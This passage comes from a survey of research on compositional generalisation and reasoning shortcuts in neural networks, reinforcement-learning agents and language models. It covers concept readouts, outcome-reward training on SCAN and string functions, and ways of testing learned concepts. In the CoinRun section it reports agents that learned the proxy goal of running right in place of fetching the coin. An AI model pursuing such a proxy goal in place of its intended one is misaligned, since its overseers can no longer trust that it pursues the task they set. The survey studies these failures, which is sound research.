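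They set a high standard for success. A readout trained on any set of combinations they specify as acceptable must be right on all combinations, and retraining it on a different acceptable set must not change the probabilities it gives. For concepts with two values each, one option is to accept any set with one more than half of all the combinations. Another is to accept small sets made up of a starting combination and every combination that differs from it in exactly one concept.

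Under these conditions, Uselis and colleagues prove that the vector for an image with concept values c₁, …, c_k must be a sum with one term for each concept:

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + … + u_k(c_k).

Changing one concept must also move the vector at right angles to the direction it moves when another concept changes. They found part of this structure in existing image models, including CLIP, and models with more of it tended to do better on new combinations.

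The result supports the idea that reliable recombination requires reusable parts, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed about minds. But the result's conditions cover every acceptable training set, so passing a single test is far from enough to meet them. Uselis and colleagues also train their readouts on concept labels, which a system trained on outcomes does not receive.

Suppose someone nevertheless found this structure in the driving system, with the vector (0, 0) for an empty street, (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (0, 1) for a red light and (1, 1) for both. Each vector is a sum of two terms at right angles, as the theorem requires. The merged extractor lacks this structure. It gives (0, 1) for a pedestrian, for a red light and for both, but the terms for both together should add up to (0, 2). Finding the structure would therefore rule out that proxy, although the researchers would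 need to know which images contained pedestrians to look for it. The swapped extractor gives (0, 1) for a pedestrian and (1, 0) for a red light, and its vectors fit the theorem as well as the intended ones do.

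## Agents and language models trained by outcome reward

The digit and driving systems learned from the correct answer to every training case. Agents, which are programs that act step by step in a game or simulated room, usually learn only from a sparse reward, as do language models trained on outcomes.

### Lifting and putting in a simulated room

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained an agent to follow written instructions such as "lift a helicopter" in a room containing two objects. At each step the agent received a picture of the room from its own viewpoint and chose one of 26 actions. It earned a reward for finding or lifting the right object, and the episode ended without a reward if it chose the wrong one.

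In training, the agent had to find every object but lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a similar experiment, it learned to lift all the small objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining ones in the right place over 90% of the time. Hill and colleagues caution that lifting in their simulation takes much the same movements whatever the object's shape, so the skill carries over to other objects more easily than it would for a real robot.

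Success on new combinations depended heavily on the agent's experience. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on withheld instructions.

| Task | Condition | Correct | Changed condition | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find a not box" | 6 words negated in training | 40 | 100 words negated | 78 |
| Putting objects on a bed | Flat grid seen whole from above | 40 | 3D room | 63 |
| Putting objects on a bed | Flat grid seen whole from above | 40 | Grid view centred on the agent | 60 |
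| Choosing by colour and shape | Classifier shown still pictures | 80 | Agent moving around | 100 |

Hill and colleagues attribute the last difference to the many views of each object that a moving agent gets. That is plausible, but the training signal also differed, since the classifier learned from labels and the agent from rewards.

The 40% for negation is below the 50% expected from guessing between two objects. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned "not box" as a list of the other objects it had practised negating. The held-out test exposed this proxy because the list gives the right outcome throughout training but fails when someone negates a word outside it.

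The tests give weaker evidence about whether "helicopter" means helicopter to the agent, although the reward helps more than in the driving example. An agent that confused helicopters with pencils would lose rewards whenever the room contained both, so the reward for finding an object works almost like a label for its name. But the reward cannot distinguish an agent that recognizes helicopters by their shape from one that uses another feature shared by every helicopter in the simulator, such as a characteristic size. Asking the agent to lift the helicopter instead of finding it does not distinguish the two either.

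### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to complete these levels reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

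Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

Testing the agents on more levels of the original kind could not have revealed the problem. Each new level rearranges familiar platforms, gaps and enemies, so completing one shows that an agent can recombine its skills. But the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same reward.

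Moving the coin could count as a held-out combination test, since the agent had seen coins and the middle of a level but never the two together. Tests at Hadley's strong level similarly put a familiar word in a new position. The test would not meet Wiedemer and colleagues' stricter condition, because the coin's position had only one value in training. Either way, it was informative because the two goals required different routes once the coin was moved.

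Even then, the raw score could have been mistaken for partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but the baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a player running to the right often touches the coin in passing. The trained agent did not seek the coin out, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

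Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Going by the 55.50% baseline, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in about 45% of those levels and lost only about 1% of its total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

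These figures do not transfer to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The training method in the coin experiment uses two components, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate was high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. To find out what each component was responding to, the researchers made the end wall passable. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor's proxy was "go right" and the critic's was closer to "be at the wall". Ordinary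 levels don't distinguish these proxies, because the wall stops the agent.

### Symbols learned from rewards

Some designers give an agent a description of its task in symbols and leave it to discover what the symbols refer to. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies this in a small grid world with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and some lava. In the main example, the agent knows that it must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, but it does not know which pictures show it standing on the pickaxe. It must assign five symbols, one for each item and one for an empty cell, and can check its assignment only against the rewards it receives.

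A single reward at the end gives the agent little information about the symbols here. Umili and colleagues point out that a failed attempt would provide no feedback about them, and a successful one would reveal only that the last item visited was the pickaxe, the lava or the door. They therefore used rewards that rise as the agent gets closer to completing the task. With these rewards, agents earned nearly as much as agents given the symbols' meanings, especially when they received their coordinates instead of a picture.

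More frequent rewards do not determine every symbol, though. In the example, the agent can permute the symbols for the three required items in 3! = 6 ways without changing any reward. It can also read the gem and the empty cell each as either "gem" or "empty", which gives four possibilities. There are therefore 6 × 4 = 24 readings, including the intended one. The table applies the same reasoning to variations on the task.

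| Task | Readings that fit every reward | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Visit pickaxe, lava and door in any order | 24 | 23 |
| The same, without ever touching the gem | 6 | 5 |
| Visit pickaxe, then lava, then door | 4 | 3 |
| The same, without ever touching the gem | 1 | 0 |

Giving rewards at each stage rather than only at the end makes it easier to find a reading that fits, but in these tasks it does not change how many readings fit.

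Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts *unremovable* because they remain even if the agent experiences every possible sequence of events. Out of 5⁵ = 3,125 possible readings, their program found that an average of 27.3 remain for tasks that involve only visits and 6 for tasks that also include something to avoid. By their formula, both averages include the intended reading. A new map with familiar items in new places only produces another sequence of the same five symbols, so an agent that mistakes the door for the pickaxe and vice versa will pass every held-out test of the "any order" task.

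*Time to Reason* (2026) addresses the same problem with even less feedback, a single yes-or-no label for each sequence of images. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by giving the agent labels first. The agent learns its symbols from recordings that mark which properties hold at each moment, then uses those symbols to reward itself on new tasks. It learned behaviours that never appeared in the recordings. This is evidence that the agent can recombine its symbols, but their meanings came from the labels.

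### Rewarding whole answers on SCAN and COGS

Language models do not start from nothing, as most of these agents do. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, took two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and compared ordinary supervised training with outcome rewards on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ. Supervised training corrects a model on each successive piece of the official answer. In outcome training, the model writes eight complete answers to each question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The update depends on how that reward compares with the rest of the group:

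Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of the eight answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the right ones get about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

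Fu and Liu found that training on outcome rewards from scratch was unstable, so they began with a supervised warm-up on correct answers. Their results therefore show what rewards add to supervised training, but not that rewards alone would have been enough.

The experiments used two rewards. The *binary* reward gives credit only for exactly correct answers. The *composite* reward gives partial credit for including the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on new combinations, averaged over three runs.

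| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer answers | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, third split | 77.4 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 75.9 |

Rewards improved results in every row, but several gains are only one or two points, and Fu and Liu do not report how much the runs varied. Neither reward was consistently better than the other. The largest gain was on SCAN's longer answers, where Llama still got more than three quarters of them wrong.

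Most of that gain came from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. When Llama had ten attempts at each of the longer SCAN commands, at least one was right 23.8% of the time after supervised training, 23.8% with the binary reward and 24.4% with the composite reward. With a single attempt, it was right 11.0%, 18.6% and 23.9% of the time. Fu and Liu also found that supervised models' wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery contained more fragments that were common in training. The rewards seem to have weakened a tendency to repeat familiar sequences.

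The composite reward shows how a score for structure can miss errors in content. For "jump twice and turn left", the right answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN. The reward for parts checks only that JUMP and LTURN both appear. The reward for the pattern replaces each action with a placeholder, giving "first, first, second", and compares the placeholders. By the published formula, LTURN LTURN JUMP receives full marks from both, although it swaps jumping and turning. The warm-up presumably prevented this swap, since the models had already practised writing the correct action for each word. The binary reward would also have marked this answer wrong.

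### Composing f and g

Critics argue that outcome training only makes a model use its existing abilities more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a language model what each function does individually, then rewarded it for correct final answers to problems that chained two functions, such as f(g(x)).

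The model learned to solve pairs of functions it had not been trained on, and it also improved on chains of more than two functions, which had not appeared in the reward stage. Supervised training on the same kind of data did not have this effect. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model could already do that task's single steps.

Whether the model learned to combine functions depended on the problems it was trained on. In their first write-up, Yuan and colleagues report that when the model was rewarded for single functions, it became excellent at them but could not combine them. Other studies found similar effects. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models rewarded on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that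 training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not improve performance on combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for the smallest of four models and from 58.5% to 78.4% for the largest.

Programming is an apparent exception. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations of simulation skills, such as moving boxes and gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper attributes this to the task, since a program can often combine two skills by joining two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new idea.

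Researchers disagree about whether rewards can create the ability to compose or only strengthen it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems with disguised numbers, which it could solve by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. After supervised training on both methods, the model learned from rewards to pick the right one for each problem, and it scored at least 95% on harder problems. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Like Yuan and colleagues, the researchers found that rewards can make a model better at chaining steps, but they saw no new method emerge and regard the gain as an improvement to a method the model already has. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, by contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) concluded that rewards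 can create compositional strategies, after studying an artificial setting in which they knew what the model had seen before the rewards began.

Part of the disagreement may be due to how often a model succeeds before training with rewards begins. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on chains of four string functions. With rewards alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on compositions brought it to about 40%, and rewards then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, the figures were 48% and 61%. An outcome reward can strengthen a rare success, but only if the model produces one during training. If a model is right 1% of the time and writes eight answers per problem, it will produce at least one correct answer on only about 8% of problems. If it is right 40% of the time, it will do so on about 98%.

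These studies often measure new combinations by their number of steps, which makes it hard to separate the effect of composition from that of length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates them by representing solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as trees of operations. After outcome training, models produced trees with shapes that were not in their training data, which suggests that they were reusing parts. But among trees of the same depth, the models remained weak on those that branched mainly to the right, so a model that scores well on problems of a given length may still be consistently weak on some tree shapes.

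*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) attributes the gains from rewards to internal modules that the model recombines. It reuses 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions and tests the model on combinations that appeared in neither the supervised nor the reward stage. Success on these combinations is good evidence that the model behaves systematically, but not that it has such modules.

### Where the meanings came from

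The string experiments are fairly strong evidence that outcome rewards can improve a model's ability to recombine skills. They are not evidence that such rewards give the skills their intended meanings, because supervised training had already taught the model those meanings by showing it what each function does to many strings.

Without that stage, the rewards might not determine which meaning the model learns for each function. The easier set in *Compositional Self-Improvement* includes functions that rotate a string and functions that change its case. Suppose f moves the first letter to the end and g capitalizes every letter. Then f(g(abc)) and g(f(abc)) are both BCA. A model that swapped the meanings of f and g would get every chain of one f and one g right, in either order and on any string. Testers would detect the swap by asking for f alone, or for f applied twice.

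## What concept labels, retraining and inspection add

A tester can catch a model that has swapped f and g by asking for f alone, because the tester knows what f should do to a string. The equivalent question for the driving system is whether a picture shows a pedestrian, and someone has to label the picture before a tester can mark the answer. With these labels, researchers can directly compare a system's concepts with the true ones. They can also train several systems and compare their concepts with each other, or examine the inside of a single system.

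### Labelling the concepts

Designers tend to assume that a concept's name matches its meaning. Marconato and colleagues trace this assumption to ordinary programming, where someone who writes a rule for adding two digits names the left and right digits, and the program uses those names as intended. A trained system might instead use the symbols meant for the left digit to record the right one.

Concept labels directly test whether a system has the intended concepts. A full set of them leaves no shortcuts, because it works like a task rule that gives every combination its own outcome. Labels on all four kinds of street scene would rule out the swapped car and the other 25 unintended driving remappings. The earlier bound on outcome errors also applies to concepts, so if a system's concepts matched the labels on all of 300 randomly drawn images, its concept error rate would be below about 1%,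 with 95% confidence.

If the concepts do not match, accuracy alone does not reveal what went wrong. A confusion matrix does. It has a row for each true combination of values and a column for each combination the system gives, and each cell records how often the two occur together. Bortolotti and colleagues include these matrices in rsbench, along with a summary measure called *concept collapse*:

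collapse = 1 − p/m.

Here p is the number of different combinations the system outputs, and m is the number of combinations that occur among the true values, the system's values or both. The table applies the measure to the driving shortcuts from the earlier table, assuming the four kinds of scene are equally common. The merged system turns on "red light" for anything that requires a stop. The scrambled system detects pedestrians correctly but turns on "red light" when the scene has either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both.

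| System | Scenes with both values right | Combinations given (p) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 4 of 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Swapped | 2 of 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Merged | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 2 of 4 | 4 | 0 |

The three faulty systems have the same accuracy, and collapse detects only the merged one. Collapse also missed faulty concepts in practice on rsbench's shape patterns, where logic tensor networks had a collapse of 0.00 and a concept F1 score of only 35%.

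Collapse has the advantage that testers can count p without labels. If a system uses only two symbols on data that contains all ten digits, its collapse is 0.8, and testers can see that something is wrong. However, the formula counts a symbol as used even if it appears only once. Eight misreadings in 10,000 images, each producing a different unused symbol, would reduce the same system's collapse to 0.

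Labels also depend on people, who may not see the distinction the designers intend. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each of their 18 invented words and asked them to name new pictures. The majority answer was the intended word only 63% of the time, partly because people had trouble telling clean edges from fuzzy ones, which the networks could distinguish. If the researchers had taken their labels from these people, a network with the right concepts would have appeared to have the wrong ones.

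More basically, labels test a concept only on the labelled pictures. In Lovering and Pavlick's experiment with correlated colours, for example, a network that relied only on colour would have matched the labels on 99% of pictures like those in training. Even when labels exclude every remapping of the concept values, they cannot exclude a cue that accompanies the concept in all the labelled pictures.

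### Comparing systems that get the same answers

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, look for ambiguous concepts without concept labels. Suppose two driving systems make every decision correctly, but one reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the other reports a pedestrian in both cases. They disagree about every such picture, so at least one is wrong each time, and the training data cannot have determined which. Averaging their outputs for these pictures gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each, while "green light" stays certain if both systems recognise green lights.

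Agreement between separately trained systems is much weaker evidence, because networks of the same design may all tend to learn the same shortcut. If training leads to a particular shortcut nine times out of ten, five separately trained systems will all learn it 59% of the time, and in those cases their concepts will agree perfectly.

The bears method therefore trains the systems one after another and rewards each for differing from the ones before it. System t is trained to maximise

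log-likelihood + γ₁ KL(p_t ‖ p̄) + γ₂ H(p_t).

The log-likelihood rewards correct outcomes, as in ordinary training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's concept probabilities p_t are from p̄, the average over all the systems so far, including the new one. H is the entropy of p_t, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the KL and entropy terms count.

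The researchers tested the method on sums of the digits 0 to 4, using training pairs that they say determined only the meaning of 0. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. For example, a system that is 90% sure of its readings and right half the time has a calibration error of 40%. The table gives DeepProbLog's results in percent. It includes deep ensembles, an older method that also combines varied systems but does not use the task rule to make them differ.

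| Method | Digit sums: answers | Digit sums: concepts | BDD-OIA driving: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 2 | 69 | 84 |
| Several systems, deep ensembles | 1 | 64 | 79 |
| Several systems, bears | 9 | 37 | 58 |

The single system's confidence in its answers was nearly perfect and did not reveal problems with its concepts. Deep ensembles helped only slightly, which the researchers take as a sign that the task rule should guide how the systems differ. With the bears method, the combined system was unsure about every digit except 0, as it should have been.

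A held-out combination test would also have detected these shortcuts, because almost all the answers to sums outside the training data were wrong. But it would not have shown which digits to distrust.

The method's main drawback is computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of systems. Five to ten were enough in these experiments. In theory, representing all the ambiguity may require as many systems as there are remappings that fit, which is 27 for the simple driving task and 65,536 for the earlier task with three bits. Agreement among ten systems therefore gives little information about the remappings that none of them learned.

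Disagreement between systems can also be misleading. The answers became somewhat less well calibrated with bears, and some of the systems may have been slightly less accurate because they had to differ from the others. Systems that learn their own task rules may differ only in which symbol they use for each concept, so researchers would have to match up the symbols before comparing the systems. No comparison can expose a cue that agrees with the intended concept in every available picture.

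Comparing systems is perhaps most useful for deciding which labels to collect. In an experiment with shape patterns, the researchers gave DeepProbLog ten labelled red squares and then let it request labels for the objects it was least sure about. With the bears method, its concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 requests. Without bears, it levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects. The system's answers were highly accurate throughout, so their accuracy did not show when it had enough labels.

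### Reading a concept from inside a network

Both methods are easiest to use on systems that store each concept in a separate place. Most networks do not, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier meant to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. Training the probe requires concept labels and access to the network. If the probe predicts the concept successfully, the network has kept the information.

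A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. Vegner and colleagues point to work in which probes recovered properties that had nothing to do with how well the network did its task, including properties that appeared in the data only as random noise. This could easily happen in the merged driving system. Pedestrians and traffic lights look different, so the early layers of its extractor may respond to them differently. A probe could then detect pedestrians perfectly in those layers, even though every decision depends on a "red light" value that does not distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights.

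A probe can also miss a concept that is present. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of internal values with a threshold. In the scrambled driving system, the light is red exactly when only one of the two concept values is on. No weighted sum can express this condition, so a linear probe on those values would fail despite having all the information it needs. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with TCAV, the linear method they used to extract concepts from ordinary networks. TCAV can misjudge what a network has learned even when the probe does well on new examples.

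The network studied by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) had the right variables but did not use them on new combinations. Vegner and colleagues report that the researchers then added a second network, which took the decoded variables as its input. The combined system succeeded on the new combinations, so the first network's internal activity had already contained enough information to handle them.

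*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) reached a similar result. The researchers divided a transformer into one part that summarised a set of examples and another that used the summary to make predictions. The first part learned the correct hidden variables in many tasks, but the model predicted no better than an ordinary transformer on either familiar or unfamiliar kinds of case. When the researchers replaced the second part with the known correct function, predictions on unfamiliar cases often improved considerably. In both studies, a combination test would have recorded a failure, and it would have been wrong to attribute that failure to the concepts.

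### Changing a concept and checking the output

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept inside the network and seeing what happens to the output. Lovering and Pavlick made this the last of four "unit tests", which they based on Fodor's 1998 account of what concepts must be. They applied the tests to five image networks, three of them pretrained.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
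|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Changing a feature of the picture changes the word accordingly | Passed, but less well when colour went with the word |
| Type | One detector finds the feature in every combination | Largely passed |
| Modular | Erasing one feature leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| Causal | Erasing a feature stops the network from using it | All five failed |

The causal test is the erasing experiment mentioned earlier. If erasing had removed only the layout of a picture, the network should have guessed among the three layouts with 33% accuracy and still told shapes and edges apart. Instead, accuracy on layout stayed far above 33%, and erasing more information lowered accuracy on all the features, including those the researchers had tried to preserve.

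One possible explanation is that the network has a separate symbol for the whole combination "dax" and uses that symbol to choose its word. It might also record "oval" and "horizontal" without using either. The other three tests cannot exclude this possibility, which is why the causal test matters. But the erasing method may also explain the result. It removed only information that a linear probe could read, and the researchers applied it only to the final internal state.

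Lovering and Pavlick also probed the earlier layers, where probes could recognise features such as "oval" before they could recognise whole words. The overall error rates were close to what would be expected if the network assembled words from features. However, until the final layer, the feature probes and the word probes mostly made mistakes on different pictures. They consider this inconclusive, because two probes that were both guessing would also make mistakes on different pictures.

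In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) removed parts of the network instead of information. In one task, the network saw four pictures, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to find the fourth, which broke this rule. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately or compare each picture with a single template.

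After training, the researchers searched the network for a small set of connections that could check "inside" on its own. They tested this set on problems where the odd picture broke only the "inside" condition and on others where it broke only the "touching" condition. If the network had separate checks, the set should do better on the first kind of problem and the rest of the network should do better on the second. If the network used a single template, neither part should do better on one kind than on the other.

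Most of the results favoured separate checks, both in image networks and in a small language model that had learned rules of grammatical agreement. In one task, the network seemed to have a compact check for whether shapes were touching but a more diffuse one for the number of shapes. The search for these checks might find a suitable set of connections even in an untrained network, so the researchers repeated it on untrained networks. Three of the patterns of results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those in the untrained networks.

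A system with separate parts for different concepts may still fail on new combinations. Lepori and colleagues point out that a system with separate representations of colour and shape could still call a blue circle red if its training had led it to treat blue as very unlikely. They also discuss Csordás and colleagues (2021), who found that sets of connections that solved one part of SCAN often failed on other parts. Csordás and colleagues did not look for individual operations, such as "twice", so they may have missed reusable parts in the networks.

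Other interventions have been more successful. Vegner and colleagues describe work by Todd and colleagues (2024) and Merullo and colleagues (2024), who extracted components of trained networks that had predictable effects when recombined in other contexts. Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found "binding vectors", which large language models use to track which things go together. Models might use these vectors to distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", but the experiment used sentences whose subject and object could not be swapped.

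Interventions are better at showing that a network uses a value than at showing what the value means. Suppose an engineer shows the swapped car a picture of a pedestrian with no red light. Switching off the car's "red light" value changes its decision from "stop" to "go", while switching off its "pedestrian" value has no effect. In the intended car, only switching off the "pedestrian" value would change the decision. But the engineer can tell the two cars apart only by knowing that the picture shows a pedestrian. Without such labels, the two sets of results look the same, because in both cars switching off each value changes the decision in one of the four kinds of scene.

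### Choosing what to look for

An analyst who inspects a network must decide which concept to look for. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires them to specify each check in advance. If a network divides a task differently than the analyst expects, the search may find nothing or only a partial match.

The probe is also a learned system, and its training examples may fit more than one concept. Lovering and Pavlick ran a held-out combination test when they tried their detectors on unfamiliar words. The test excluded detectors that worked only for smooth ovals, for instance, but a "horizontal" detector might still respond to any group of shapes that is wider than it is tall. If every horizontal arrangement is wider than it is tall, no new combination of shape, edge and arrangement could separate "horizontal" from "wider than tall".

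Inspection therefore reduces the original problem but does not remove it. If a pedestrian and a red light both mean "stop", training on outcomes cannot distinguish them, even when they look nothing alike. A probe trained on labelled pictures has to distinguish them. The probe may still be detecting a cue that occurs in the same pictures as pedestrians, but testers can look for pictures that contain one without the other.

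Some tasks also provide a standard for checking many concepts at once. Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose work Vegner and colleagues summarise, trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan and asked it for the turns needed to get from one place to another. It predicted the next step extremely well, but the street map it had learned contained roads that do not and could not exist. The share of valid routes fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours, which are much like held-out combinations because the streets are familiar but the route is new. The failed detours showed that the model's map was wrong, and the researchers could find the errors by comparing it with the real streets, but no equivalent reference exists for everything that should count as a pedestrian.

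Inspection can also suggest a rival that nobody had thought to test. In the CoinRun experiment, for example, the critic's estimates gave the researchers a reason to make the end wall passable.
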